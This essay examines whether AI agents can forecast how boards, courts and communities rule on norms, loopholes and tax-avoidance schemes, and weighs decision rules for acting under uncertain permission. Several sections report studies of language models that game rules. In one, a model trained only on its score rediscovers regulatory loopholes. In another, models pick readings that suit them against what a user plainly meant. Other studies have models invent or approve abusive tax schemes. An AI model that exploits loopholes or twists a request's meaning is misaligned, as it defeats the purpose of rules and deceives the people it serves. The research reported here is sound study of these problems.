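Many norms have no court or board to rule on them, so the authoritative body is the community. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict the community's judgments. The study combined 37 acts with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In a sample of 555 Americans, each person rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. Models then estimated the average rating for every scenario.

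GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average rating by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people's ratings did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 98% of the people, or at least 96% when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, like the people's ratings.

The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average rating, while people gave their own opinions. Someone who knows that most Americans dislike kissing at the cinema but personally sees no harm in it would lose points for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. This is plausible, but to find out whether the models know the norms better, a test would have to ask people to predict the average too.

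The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.4, perhaps because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model gives only partly independent confirmation.

Models can do this well and still often fail to work out one hidden rule in *NormGym*'s café. One likely reason is that books, films and advice columns have described American manners at length, but nobody has written about the café's rule. Strimling and colleagues also told the models which act, situation and country to consider, while an agent at work first has to notice that an act raises a question.

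A high average score can also hide these failures. Suppose a model judges 95% of ordinary acts correctly but misjudges every act covered by a peculiar local rule. If such rules cover one act in twenty, the model still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. It would score much lower as an agent in a small firm with many such rules.

An agent can't predict what will happen to it from the average opinion alone, even if it has the average right. A middling average can come from sharply divided opinions, as with readings of an unclear rule, so the agent would also need to know the spread of opinions and have some idea of who is likely to object.

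People may also hold an AI agent to a different standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated the appropriateness of different ways of splitting money with a stranger. They rated most splits, including an equal one, as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. An agent that predicts reactions to its conduct from how people react to one another may therefore expect too much tolerance.

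### When the authority changes

A forecast based on past rulings assumes the body will keep deciding the same way. New members, a new chair or public criticism can change how it decides. The founder of FantasySCOTUS thinks recent appointments have made the Supreme Court more predictable, but a forecaster still has to learn the new pattern.

As with unwritten rules that change, it is hard to decide how much to discount old evidence. Suppose the compliance board forbade free goods in 8 of 10 cases under its former chair and in 1 of 4 under the new one. Counting every case equally gives 9/14, or 64%. Using only the new chair's cases gives 25%, but that estimate rests on just four cases. If each older case counts as a quarter of a case, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(2.5 + 4), or 46%.

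Zheng and colleagues compared several such methods for building their profiles. Giving more weight to recent opinions raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, a plain average raised it by 11.7, and using only the latest opinion relevant to each question raised it by 8.8. So for judges whose views change slowly, discarding old opinions lowers accuracy more than keeping them does. That may not hold for a board that has just replaced most of its members, and an agent should be less sure of any estimate until the new board has ruled a few times.

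### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, which changes the cases left to forecast. Lera and colleagues suggest that if both sides of a lawsuit had access to forecasts, they could settle earlier because they would have less to disagree about. The courts would then be left with the doubtful cases. A forecaster's accuracy on decided cases would fall even if its skill stayed the same.

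Retraining on recent rulings could make this worse. Suppose buyers receive 100 offers, and the board would forbid 90% of one half and 10% of the other. If buyers accept every offer and the board reviews them all, it forbids 50. Once purchasing agents can tell the halves apart, they decline the riskier half, and the board forbids only 5 of the 50 offers it now sees. A model trained only on these newer rulings could predict that the board will allow most offers, and start accepting risky ones again. To avoid this, the model needs to keep learning from the older rulings, or occasionally ask the board about offers the model would decline.

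The authority may also respond to being predicted. Samaha (2008) asked in *Judicial Transparency in an Age of Prediction* what an age of predictable judicial behaviour would look like. Some jurisdictions, including France, have since outlawed the use of algorithms to predict or evaluate how judges behave (*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, 2024). An agent that profiles judges to work out what the law permits may therefore be acting illegally in those jurisdictions.

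Other forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. If board members draft their rulings with the same model that the purchasing agent consults, the agent's forecasts will become more accurate without the agent understanding the code any better. Forecasts can also shift informal norms. If a thousand retailers' agents decline free goods because a model predicts disapproval, accepting them will become unusual, and people may start to disapprove. To check whether forecasts affect its own rulings, a board could keep the forecasts for a random half of its cases sealed until it has decided them, then compare its decisions in the two halves.

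## Loopholes and the doctrines that close them

A loophole is a way to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose the retailer's purchasing code requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000, and the purchasing agent wants $15,000 worth of nightwear from one supplier. The agent places two orders of $7,500 on consecutive days. On a literal reading, neither order needs approval, but the compliance board would probably add them together and find a violation.

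To find this loophole, the agent has to read the rule closely and search for acts that its wording permits. Knowing whether the loophole will stand takes a different ability, because the agent has to predict how the board treats conduct that follows the code's wording but not its purpose.

Tax law is a good place to study the second ability, because courts have spent about a century explaining why they accept some schemes and reject others. They reject schemes under anti-avoidance doctrines, which let an authority disregard an arrangement that meets the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that taxpayers may generally plan around the detailed rules, but that courts can deny them a benefit even when they meet the literal requirements.

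Courts let some loopholes stand, so an agent that expects every loophole to fail will sometimes be wrong. In Summa Holdings v. Commissioner (2017), a family combined two tax breaks to move money from its business into tax-free retirement accounts. The IRS, the American tax authority, argued that the payments were really dividends. An appeals court sided with the family, partly because the family had used a type of company that Congress created only to save tax.

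### Substance over form

Under the doctrine of substance over form, courts judge a transaction for tax purposes by what people did, not by what they called it. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it transferred them to a new company, which issued all its own stock to her. Within days she dissolved the new company, received the 1,000 shares and sold them for $133,333. She reported a gain of $76,008 at the lower rate for capital gains.

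Each step matched the statute's definition of a tax-free "reorganization", and the first tribunal to hear the case ruled for her on that ground. The US Supreme Court ruled against her. It disregarded her wish to save tax, judged the transaction by what had happened, and found it "a mere device" with no business purpose. The new company had never done any business, and nobody had meant it to.

In such a case, a court asks whether the thing the statute describes really happened. A scheme doesn't fail just because its users want to pay less tax, since people who pay into a pension often want that too. A forecaster that read only the statute would have agreed with the first tribunal and got the final result wrong.

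### Treating several steps as one

Under the step transaction doctrine, courts combine steps that are separate in form and tax them as a single transaction. American courts have used three tests to decide when to do so:

- Binding commitment: when the taxpayer took the first step, was there already a legal obligation to take the last?
- End result: were the steps parts of one plan to reach a result that the taxpayer intended from the start?
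- Interdependence: would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?

The tests can give different results for the two nightwear orders. The compliance board would find no binding commitment, because the agent could have cancelled its plan after the first order. The orders are not clearly interdependent either, since the shops could sell the first batch without the second. But under the end-result test, the board would combine the orders, because the agent intended from the start to buy $15,000 worth of goods. To predict the ruling, the agent has to know which test the board prefers as well as what each one requires.

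### The American economic substance test

Congress wrote another judge-made doctrine, economic substance, into section 7701(o) of the tax code through the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. A taxpayer who relies on a possible profit must show that the expected profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. An expected profit of $2 on a scheme that saves $100 in tax would be unlikely to qualify.

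The statute leaves open when the doctrine is relevant. Judges must decide this question "as if this subsection had never been enacted", so they must look to the older cases. Two recent rulings give different guidance.

The first is *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), which concerned a Texas eye surgeon who set up his own small insurance companies. His businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums over several years and deducted the payments. Commercial insurers covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Dr Patel's assistant once asked for the maximum he could pay in, and the premiums stayed under the $1.2 million limit for a tax break. Much of the money circled back to his own insurers within a year.

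All 18 judges who took part agreed that the doctrine applied and that the Patels owed penalties. They also held that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine* argues that this step makes the doctrine much less likely to catch routine transactions.

The second ruling concerned Liberty Global, a telecommunications group. A 2017 tax reform created a deduction for certain foreign dividends and a new tax on certain foreign income. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the group exploited a gap between the dates the two took effect. The first three steps of its four-step plan, Project Soy, generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings, so that the gain from selling a subsidiary in the fourth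 step would count as a deductible dividend.

In April 2026, the federal Tenth Circuit appeals court ruled against the group by two votes to one. Murphy (2026), writing for the majority, treated the doctrine's relevance as the deciding question. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers With an Opinion*, the majority found the doctrine relevant at least when a taxpayer mechanically uses the code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". In a further opinion in August (Tenth Circuit, 2026), the dissenting judge objected that this test relies too much on courts and the government to tell taxpayers where they stand.

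The objection is strong because the dispute is mostly about what Congress intended. A lawyer who already knows that Congress didn't intend a benefit has little need for a test of relevance. The ruling also makes a taxpayer's location matter, since the Tax Court follows the federal appeals court for the taxpayer's region. A company in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit, may therefore face a broader test than one in a state where the federal appeals court has not ruled on the point.

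A forecaster also has to predict what the court will count as the transaction. Some steps of Project Soy were ordinary business dealings, but the court judged the plan as an integrated whole, as Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains. Rosenberg (2019) had already argued in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* that how a court defines the transaction can determine the result, and that the 2010 statute left courts as free to define it as before. The nightwear orders show how the definition can matter, because each is a normal purchase by itself but together they look like an evasion.

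### The British and European rules

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies to arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose. A court may undo an arrangement only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because the court asks whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, not just whether it was.

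Suppose 80 of 100 tax specialists condemn a scheme and 20 defend it with good arguments. The scheme would probably fail a single test of reasonableness, but it would probably pass the double test because the 20 hold a reasonable view. An agent predicting the outcome therefore needs to know whether a respectable minority would defend the scheme.

The Act lists circumstances for the court to consider, including whether the results fit the policy behind the tax rules, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the rules. The tax authority has to prove its case and must normally consult an independent advisory panel first. The court must take the panel's opinion into account. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against an arrangement that used gold bullion to reward employees.

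The EU's rule is Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016, which covers corporate tax. Member states must ignore an arrangement if three things are true:

- A main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage.
- The advantage defeats the object or purpose of the applicable tax law.
- The arrangement is not genuine, meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

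The EU's Court of Justice explained how such conditions fit together in Nordcurrent (April 2025), a case on a similarly worded rule about dividends. Lithuanian officials had refused a company an exemption for dividends from its British subsidiary, which they considered artificial. The court held that even if a subsidiary is artificial, officials must also show that the company gained a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. They must also look at the arrangement's whole history, not only the day of the dividend. An agent that checked only whether the subsidiary was artificial could therefore predict too often that an arrangement would fail.

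### What a doubtful scheme is worth

Suppose a scheme saves 100 in tax and costs 10 to set up. An agent that reads the statute literally expects a gain of 90. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the authority will disregard the scheme, demand the 100 back and add a penalty of 40% of that tax. If the scheme stands, the taxpayer gains 90. If it fails, the taxpayer loses the penalty of 40 and the cost of 10. The expected value is

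0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 50 = +6.

At a 70% chance of failure, the expected value is 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 50 = −8. A rise of ten percentage points in the chance of failure therefore turns a small expected gain into a loss, and the literal reader's figure is far too high in both cases.

For transactions without economic substance, the American penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, rising to 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* calls the higher rate a strict liability penalty, so acting in good faith on a lawyer's advice is no defence. The disclosure must come with the tax return. The National Law Review reports that the judges in the Patel case held that later disclosure does not reduce the penalty. The UK charges 60% under its general anti-abuse rule, while the EU directive leaves penalties to each country.

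| Penalty on the unpaid tax | Expected value if 60% likely to fail | Expected value if 70% likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | +20 |
| 20% (US, disclosed) | +18 | +6 |
| 40% (US, undisclosed) | +6 | −8 |
| 60% (UK) | −6 | −22 |

These figures assume that the authority is certain to audit the scheme, and they leave out interest and legal fees. If it audits only one such scheme in ten, the expected value with a 40% penalty rises to 90 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 140 = 81.6, although the chance that the authority would disregard the scheme if it audited it is still 60%.

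The example also shows how foresight makes skill at finding loopholes more useful. Suppose an agent finds many such schemes, half with a 30% chance of failing and half with a 90% chance. At a 40% penalty, each safer scheme gains 48 on average and each riskier one loses 36. An agent that can't tell them apart and uses them all gains an average of 6 per scheme, while an agent that uses only the safer half gains an average of 24 per scheme found.

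### Searching for loopholes by computer

A computer can find loopholes without understanding anything about courts. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that looks for them in company tax. The researchers translated selected laws into formal rules by hand. The program started with an American company that owned a patent, and tried different ways of setting up subsidiaries, moving the patent between them and licensing it. It calculated the profit after tax for each structure.

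Fratrič and colleagues compared only structures that did the same business in the same four countries. Profits fell in sharp steps from one group of structures to the next, whereas they would have been nearly equal if tax law treated equivalent structures alike. The researchers examined which laws the most profitable group relied on. A second program then looked for what the structures in that group had in common, and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used for about two decades to avoid billions in tax.

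The result shows that the method can work, but the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for when they chose the laws. They also found that language models were poor at translating laws into formal rules, which makes the method hard to extend. The program applies those rules literally when it calculates tax, so it could rank a scheme first even if a court would disregard it at once.

### Training a model on 72 rule systems

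Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model trained only to score well would find loopholes. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32, they took real regulations, removed the later amendments that had closed known loopholes, and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 had loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 placed the same loopholes in invented worlds.

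The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second model identified the plan's actions, predicted their consequences, and scored the plan. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system wrote a new rule against it and added that rule to the next prompt.

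On the real regulations, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of those loopholes. Without training, the same model found 53.75% of the loopholes when it wrote an equal number of plans, and 84.34% of its strategies matched one. Training therefore improved both results, but the model already had most of the ability before it was trained.

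Some of that ability may come from memory, because these loopholes are public knowledge. In the invented worlds, the trained model found 52% of the planted loopholes, fewer than the 61% found by untrained sampling. But the best version trained on the real regulations beat versions trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of known loopholes.

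The scoring also favored broad plans, because a plan got credit for every trick it mentioned, even if it developed none of them. In a system based on airline tickets, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It recommended buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off early, taking only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and not using frequent-flyer accounts. The model that did the matching agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so simple matching errors probably don't explain the main result.

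Liu and colleagues tried to deter the model by multiplying the scoring system's penalties by up to 20. The first loophole took longer to appear, but the share of loopholes found hardly changed. One explanation is that training overcomes deterrence. Another is that the simulator seldom penalised these plans, so larger penalties would make little difference. The share also includes loopholes that the model found but then stopped using.

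More importantly, when a plan exploited a loophole, the simulated authority let it keep its score and closed the loophole only from the next round on. Legislatures usually work this way, but Gregory lost her tax benefit under the rules in force when she acted. Training in this simulation would not teach a model that an authority might reject a plan that broke no written rule.

### Choosing the convenient reading

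A model can exploit a loophole even when it knows what the other person meant. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as they could while complying with users' requests. A user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, and it did so even when it had 10,000. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

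A second experiment used tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Under one rule, the client pays 30% on the first reading and 10% on the second. The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Several models changed their reading to suit the client. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, though far from every time.

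For these tax cases, Choi and colleagues asked models which rate the government would prefer the client to pay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the higher rate only 38% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B only 4%. Some models reasoned that high rates can reduce revenue by discouraging work or encouraging avoidance. That may be reasonable economics, but it is a poor guide to what a tax inspector will argue about one client's return.

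Consequences also seemed to have little effect on the models' choices. In 36 short stories, they chose the loophole about as readily when a boss made the request as when a subordinate did, whereas earlier research had found that people take the requester's position into account. Each test was a single exchange in which nobody reacted to the model's choice. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and their instructions gave them a goal that conflicted with the request, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents exploit loopholes unprompted.

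### Whether models can tell a sound scheme from a bad one

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) is the closest existing test of foresight. The researchers reconstructed 36 real American tax schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, in enough detail that someone could carry them out. Each reconstruction took an expert at least nine hours. The researchers then asked models whether each scheme was "viable", meaning it had a reasonable legal basis, and whether it was "correct", which is closer to whether it would survive in court.

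Three leading models of the time judged 34 or 35 of the schemes viable and between 22 and 31 correct. These results may overstate how badly the models failed to foresee the authorities' objections, because the prompts told them to judge by the legal texts supplied. The researchers had cut those texts down to the parts the scheme needed, so a model that followed the prompt would have ignored the economic substance doctrine unless it was included. An IRS listing is also only the agency's position, and a court may disagree with it.

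The models were generally biased towards approving schemes. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that it plainly could not work, and the three models still called 12, 14 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes viable. They made unwarranted assumptions about the facts that would let a scheme work. An agent with this habit would underestimate the chance of failure even before it considered any anti-avoidance doctrine.

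When the researchers asked two older models to invent schemes, OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 out of 36 that an expert gave full marks. In one that appears to be new, the taxpayer holds most of an investment fund, which makes two opposite bets so that one gains what the other loses. The fund closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. Other investors then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning bet. If the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 20% and each bet moves by 100, the taxpayer reports a loss of 90 and a gain of 20.

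Full marks meant that the scheme worked under the texts supplied and was commercially realistic. A court would also ask whether the scheme changed the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and it might not, because the two bets cancel out. So o1-preview clearly showed that it could find a loophole, but the grade doesn't establish whether a court would accept the scheme.

Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review its own loopholes, and it flagged only 37% as exploitative. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of honest plans the model would also flag. Judging a loophole exploitative also differs from judging it likely to fail, since the family in Summa Holdings exploited the rules and won.

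### A test of foresight

None of these studies measures whether a model can predict that an authority would reject a scheme. A direct test would need schemes that meet the wording of the rules and have known outcomes, with about half upheld and half rejected. Blair-Stanek and colleagues' 36 schemes would not be enough by themselves because most were rejected, so a model that always answered "it will fail" would score very well.

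For each scheme, researchers would give the model the facts, the statute and the relevant doctrines, with no hint that anything was suspicious. They would ask it separately whether the wording permits the scheme and how likely the authority is to disregard it. Using cases that were still undecided when the model was trained, they would compare the Brier score of its probability estimates with the score from always giving the base rate. Few such cases arise each year, so they would also need invented ones, decided by retired judges or a panel like the British one.

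The invented cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, the new company in Gregory's scheme could dissolve within days in one version and run a business for five years in the other. A model that understands the doctrine should give the second version a much lower chance of failure, and changing only the company's name should not affect its forecast. A model that classifies both versions as permitted by the wording and gives them the same chance of failure can read the statute but can't predict how a court will rule.

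The model should also forecast what would happen to schemes it invented itself, since an agent at work will mostly be judging its own plans. Liu and colleagues' simulation could provide such schemes if its authority could also take back the gains from a plan that defeated a rule's purpose. However, a model trained against such an authority might learn to make its purpose sound more respectable instead of choosing better plans. The simulated authority would therefore have to judge what the plan does rather than how the model explains it, and the final test should include some authorities that were not used in training.

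### Whether uncertain doctrines can do their job

Critics of broad doctrines say that nobody can predict how courts will apply them, and Liberty Global supports this view. The three appeal judges split two to one, and they used a different approach to relevance from the one the Tax Court had used a few months earlier. If specialists disagree this much, a model's forecast of a ruling may be little better than a guess.

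But the disputes that reach an appeals court are unusually hard. The 18 judges in the Patel case had no such trouble. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that when a similar insurance scheme came before the Tax Court in May 2026, its owner also faced a 40% penalty. A good forecaster would be confident about schemes like these and unsure about ones like Project Soy.

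Checking the forecasts in between is the more serious difficulty. The scheme in the example above changes from a gain to a loss as its failure rate rises from 60% to 70%. Researchers would need the outcomes of about 100 comparable schemes to tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence, because even with that many, the margin of error on a rate of 60% is nearly ten points. Tax courts seldom decide that many similar cases, so an agent can know that a scheme is doubtful without being able to justify the exact percentage that makes it look profitable.

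Defenders reply that uncertainty is useful because it deters people from going right up to the limit. The $10,000 limit shows the problem with precise rules, since the agent knew exactly how large an order it could place. Closing loopholes one at a time may not work either. When Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds on five rule systems, the model found 65 loopholes in the airline rules alone, despite 54 new rules against them. In some systems, later plans adapted the same trick to the new wording.

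This is a strong argument for breadth but a weaker one for uncertainty. In the tax example, a scheme that is certain to fail has an expected value of −50, while one that is 60% likely to fail has an expected value of +6, so making the prohibition less certain would encourage an agent that considers only expected value. Uncertainty deters people who dislike risk, but a large company can spread its risk over many schemes, and an AI agent may not dislike risk.

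Uncertainty can also deter conduct that the legislature wants. Suppose Congress offers a credit of 100 for solar heaters that would otherwise lose their owner 95, so the owner gains 5. If there is even a 5% chance that the IRS will wrongly deny the credit and add a 40% penalty, the owner's expected gain is 5 − 0.05 × 140 = −2, and nobody installs the heaters. Uncertain doctrines are also hard to reconcile with Hadfield and Weingast's view that people can coordinate only around clear and stable classifications.

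The British test deals with this by covering only schemes that no reasonable person would defend. Honest taxpayers have less to fear and the results are easier to predict, but some doubtful schemes get through. Another remedy is to let people ask before they act. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not give private rulings on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction, so an American company can't settle that question in advance. The retailer's agent, by contrast, can find out from the compliance board whether two orders of $7,500 count as one before it places either.

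## Deciding what to do when permission is uncertain

Once an agent has estimated how likely the authoritative body is to forbid an act, it can go ahead, change the plan, ask or refrain. When a manufacturer offers the purchasing agent 500 free garments, the agent can accept them, request a lower price instead, ask the compliance board, or order without them.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an act brings a gain G if the board permits it and a loss L if the board forbids it, while refraining brings nothing. If p is the probability that the board forbids it, acting is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Acting therefore beats refraining whenever

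p < G / (G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 400, the threshold is 0.2. If p is 0.15, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25. If the board answers reliably and the delay reduces the value by 5, asking first has an expected value of 0.85 × 100 − 5 = 80, because the agent gets the gain when the answer is yes and avoids the loss when it is no.

The formula is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. If p is actually 0.30, acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, but an agent that believes p is 0.15 will expect to gain 25 and go ahead. The table also includes a changed plan, a price cut worth 60, with a 3% chance that the board forbids it.

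| Option | Value if p = 0.15 | Value if p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the garments | 25 | −50 |
| Take a price cut instead | 46 | 46 |
| Ask first | 80 | 65 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves for a similar model that a consistent bias in an agent's confidence raises its expected loss, whether the agent is too confident or too cautious. Asking gives some protection against this. In the example, asking beats acting whenever p is above 5/400, or 1.25%, and beats refraining whenever p is below 95%, so an agent that mistakes 30% for 15% still asks. *CATWAY* (2026) derives a similar rule, under which a robot carries out a command when it is confident enough, refuses when it is doubtful enough, and asks in between.

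Asking for help is worthwhile in fewer cases when the adviser can be wrong. In the simplest case in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent should consult a more capable adviser only if its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the adviser's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for asking and L is the penalty for an error. If asking carries a penalty of 5 and an error a penalty of 400, the agent should ask a perfect adviser unless it is at least 98.75% sure. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, this threshold falls to 88.75%.

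### What the formula leaves out

Harm to other people affects the threshold only if someone includes it in L. Suppose the agent is unsure whether a regulator would forbid a certain nightwear fabric. A ban would cost the retailer 400, but a fabric that deserves a ban would also cost families 10,000 in injuries. The threshold is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%, if L includes only the retailer's loss, and 100/(100 + 10,400), or just under 1%, if it includes both. Even this larger L omits part of the harm, because a dangerous fabric can burn a child whether or not the regulator rules on it.

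The formula also treats a penalty as a price. If the gain rose from 100 to 10,000 and the loss stayed at 400, the threshold would be 96%, and the agent would go ahead with an act that the board was almost certain to forbid. That may be acceptable for a late-delivery fee, which a buyer and seller have agreed on as the price of lateness, but it is not what a legislature intends when it fines fraud. An agent that also discounts L by the chance of escaping detection, as in the earlier example of inspectors who catch one violation in ten, will break rules even more often.

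Finally, the formula describes one decision by one agent. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same model, their agents all receive the same offer, and one court will decide whether such offers are legal. If p is 0.15, the group gains 25,000 on average but has a 15% chance of losing 400,000. If 1,000 boards ruled independently instead, the group would almost certainly make a net gain. Errors in estimating p are also worse when agents share a model, because every copy makes the same mistake. If the true figure is 0.30, the group's expected loss is 50,000. But shared questions take less work to settle, since one answer from the court would serve all 1,000 retailers.

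### A fixed level of confidence

A simpler policy is for the agent to act only when it is at least 95% sure the act is permitted, whatever the stakes. The two policies lead to different decisions in all four of these cases.

| Gain | Loss | Chance of prohibition | Average value of acting | Expected-value rule | 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 89 | Act | Refrain |
| 100 | 400 | 15% | 25 | Act | Refrain |
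| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | −304 | Refrain | Act |
| 10,000 | 400 | 90% | 640 | Act | Refrain |

The fixed rule is too strict about trivial matters and too lax about serious ones. It does better in the last row, where no amount of profit can substitute for permission. It is also easier to audit because nobody has to estimate G or L, and an agent's drive to complete its task could bias both estimates.

The retailer could combine the two by setting a ceiling on p for each type of act, say 20% for discounts and 1% for product safety, and letting the agent compare expected values below it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should define which acts are high-impact, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and others can manipulate it into treating a risky act as routine. For access to personal data, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a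 model should predict what the user would allow, act only on its confident predictions and ask the user about the rest.

### Graded confidence in tax practice

American tax advisers already use a fixed set of standard phrases in tax opinions to state how likely a tax position is to succeed. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, lists six levels, from "not frivolous" to "should", and explains that the lower five correspond to legal protections from penalties. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* gives rough percentages for them. According to The Tax Adviser, the level tax return preparers need to avoid a penalty depends on the kind of position and whether they disclose it.

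| Level | Rough chance of winning | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% | An ordinary position that the return discloses |
| Substantial authority | 40% | An ordinary position without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | A tax shelter or other transaction that the IRS requires people to report, disclosed or not |

These levels are low because most tax errors can be repaired by paying what was due, with interest. Acting on a 40% chance of being right would be reckless with flammable nightwear. The disclosure rule is more useful to an agent. A preparer who tells the authority about a doubtful position needs only about half as much confidence to take it, because the authority can then check it. A purchasing agent could likewise have more freedom if it flagged doubtful orders to the board while the supplier would still accept a cancellation.

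The percentages refer to a position's chance of winning on its merits. Treasury rules forbid advisers to consider the chance that nobody will audit the return, so a position with a 10% chance of winning doesn't become acceptable because audits are rare.

Human advisers also show how such a system can go wrong. Wood LLP notes that clients may prefer a one-sided opinion in their favour. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on uncertain legal standards, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Retailers that can choose among AI models may similarly drift towards the one whose answer is most often to go ahead.

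### Asking the authority in advance

Some authorities answer questions about a planned action before anyone takes it. In the United States, the IRS issues private rulings on planned transactions, and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission issue no-action letters, in which they state that they will not recommend enforcement if a firm does exactly what it has described. The letter does not bind a court, and it offers little protection if the facts differ from the firm's description.

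Authorities may also decline to answer the hardest questions, as the IRS does on economic substance. A practitioner writing in Tax Notes reports that many taxpayers think they can get a ruling only where they don't really need one. The board in the example answered every question for 5, but asking is worth much less if an authority answers only the easy ones, because the agent would have been fairly sure of those answers anyway.

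### How vague standards change conduct

*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) showed that a vague rule can make people either too careful or not careful enough when they can't find out exactly what it requires. Suppose a regulator requires "adequate" safety testing of each batch, by which it means ten tests. Each test costs 10 and the penalty is 150. A retailer that knows the number will run ten tests, because they cost 100 in total, which is less than the penalty. The table uses invented probabilities to show the retailer's total expected cost when it doesn't know the number.

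| Tests | Cost of testing | Slightly uncertain standard | Very uncertain standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% chance of penalty: 150 | 60% chance: 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 20% chance: 130 | 45% chance: 168 |
| 12 | 120 | 5% chance: 128 | 40% chance: 180 |

If the standard is slightly uncertain, two extra tests remove most of the remaining risk, so the retailer does more than the rule requires. If it is very uncertain, testing barely changes the chance of a penalty, so the cheapest choice is not to test. An agent that minimises expected cost would follow these incentives more exactly than most people do. The remedy for the second case is a clearer standard or a larger penalty. Better forecasting would help only if the regulator's decisions follow a pattern that the retailer has missed.

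The penalty may also depend on how far the conduct falls short of the standard. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) points out that a firm gets no reward for exceeding a standard by a wide margin, but the size of a violation matters. An agent that uses a single figure for L will therefore understate the penalty for a serious violation.

### Whether models know how sure to be

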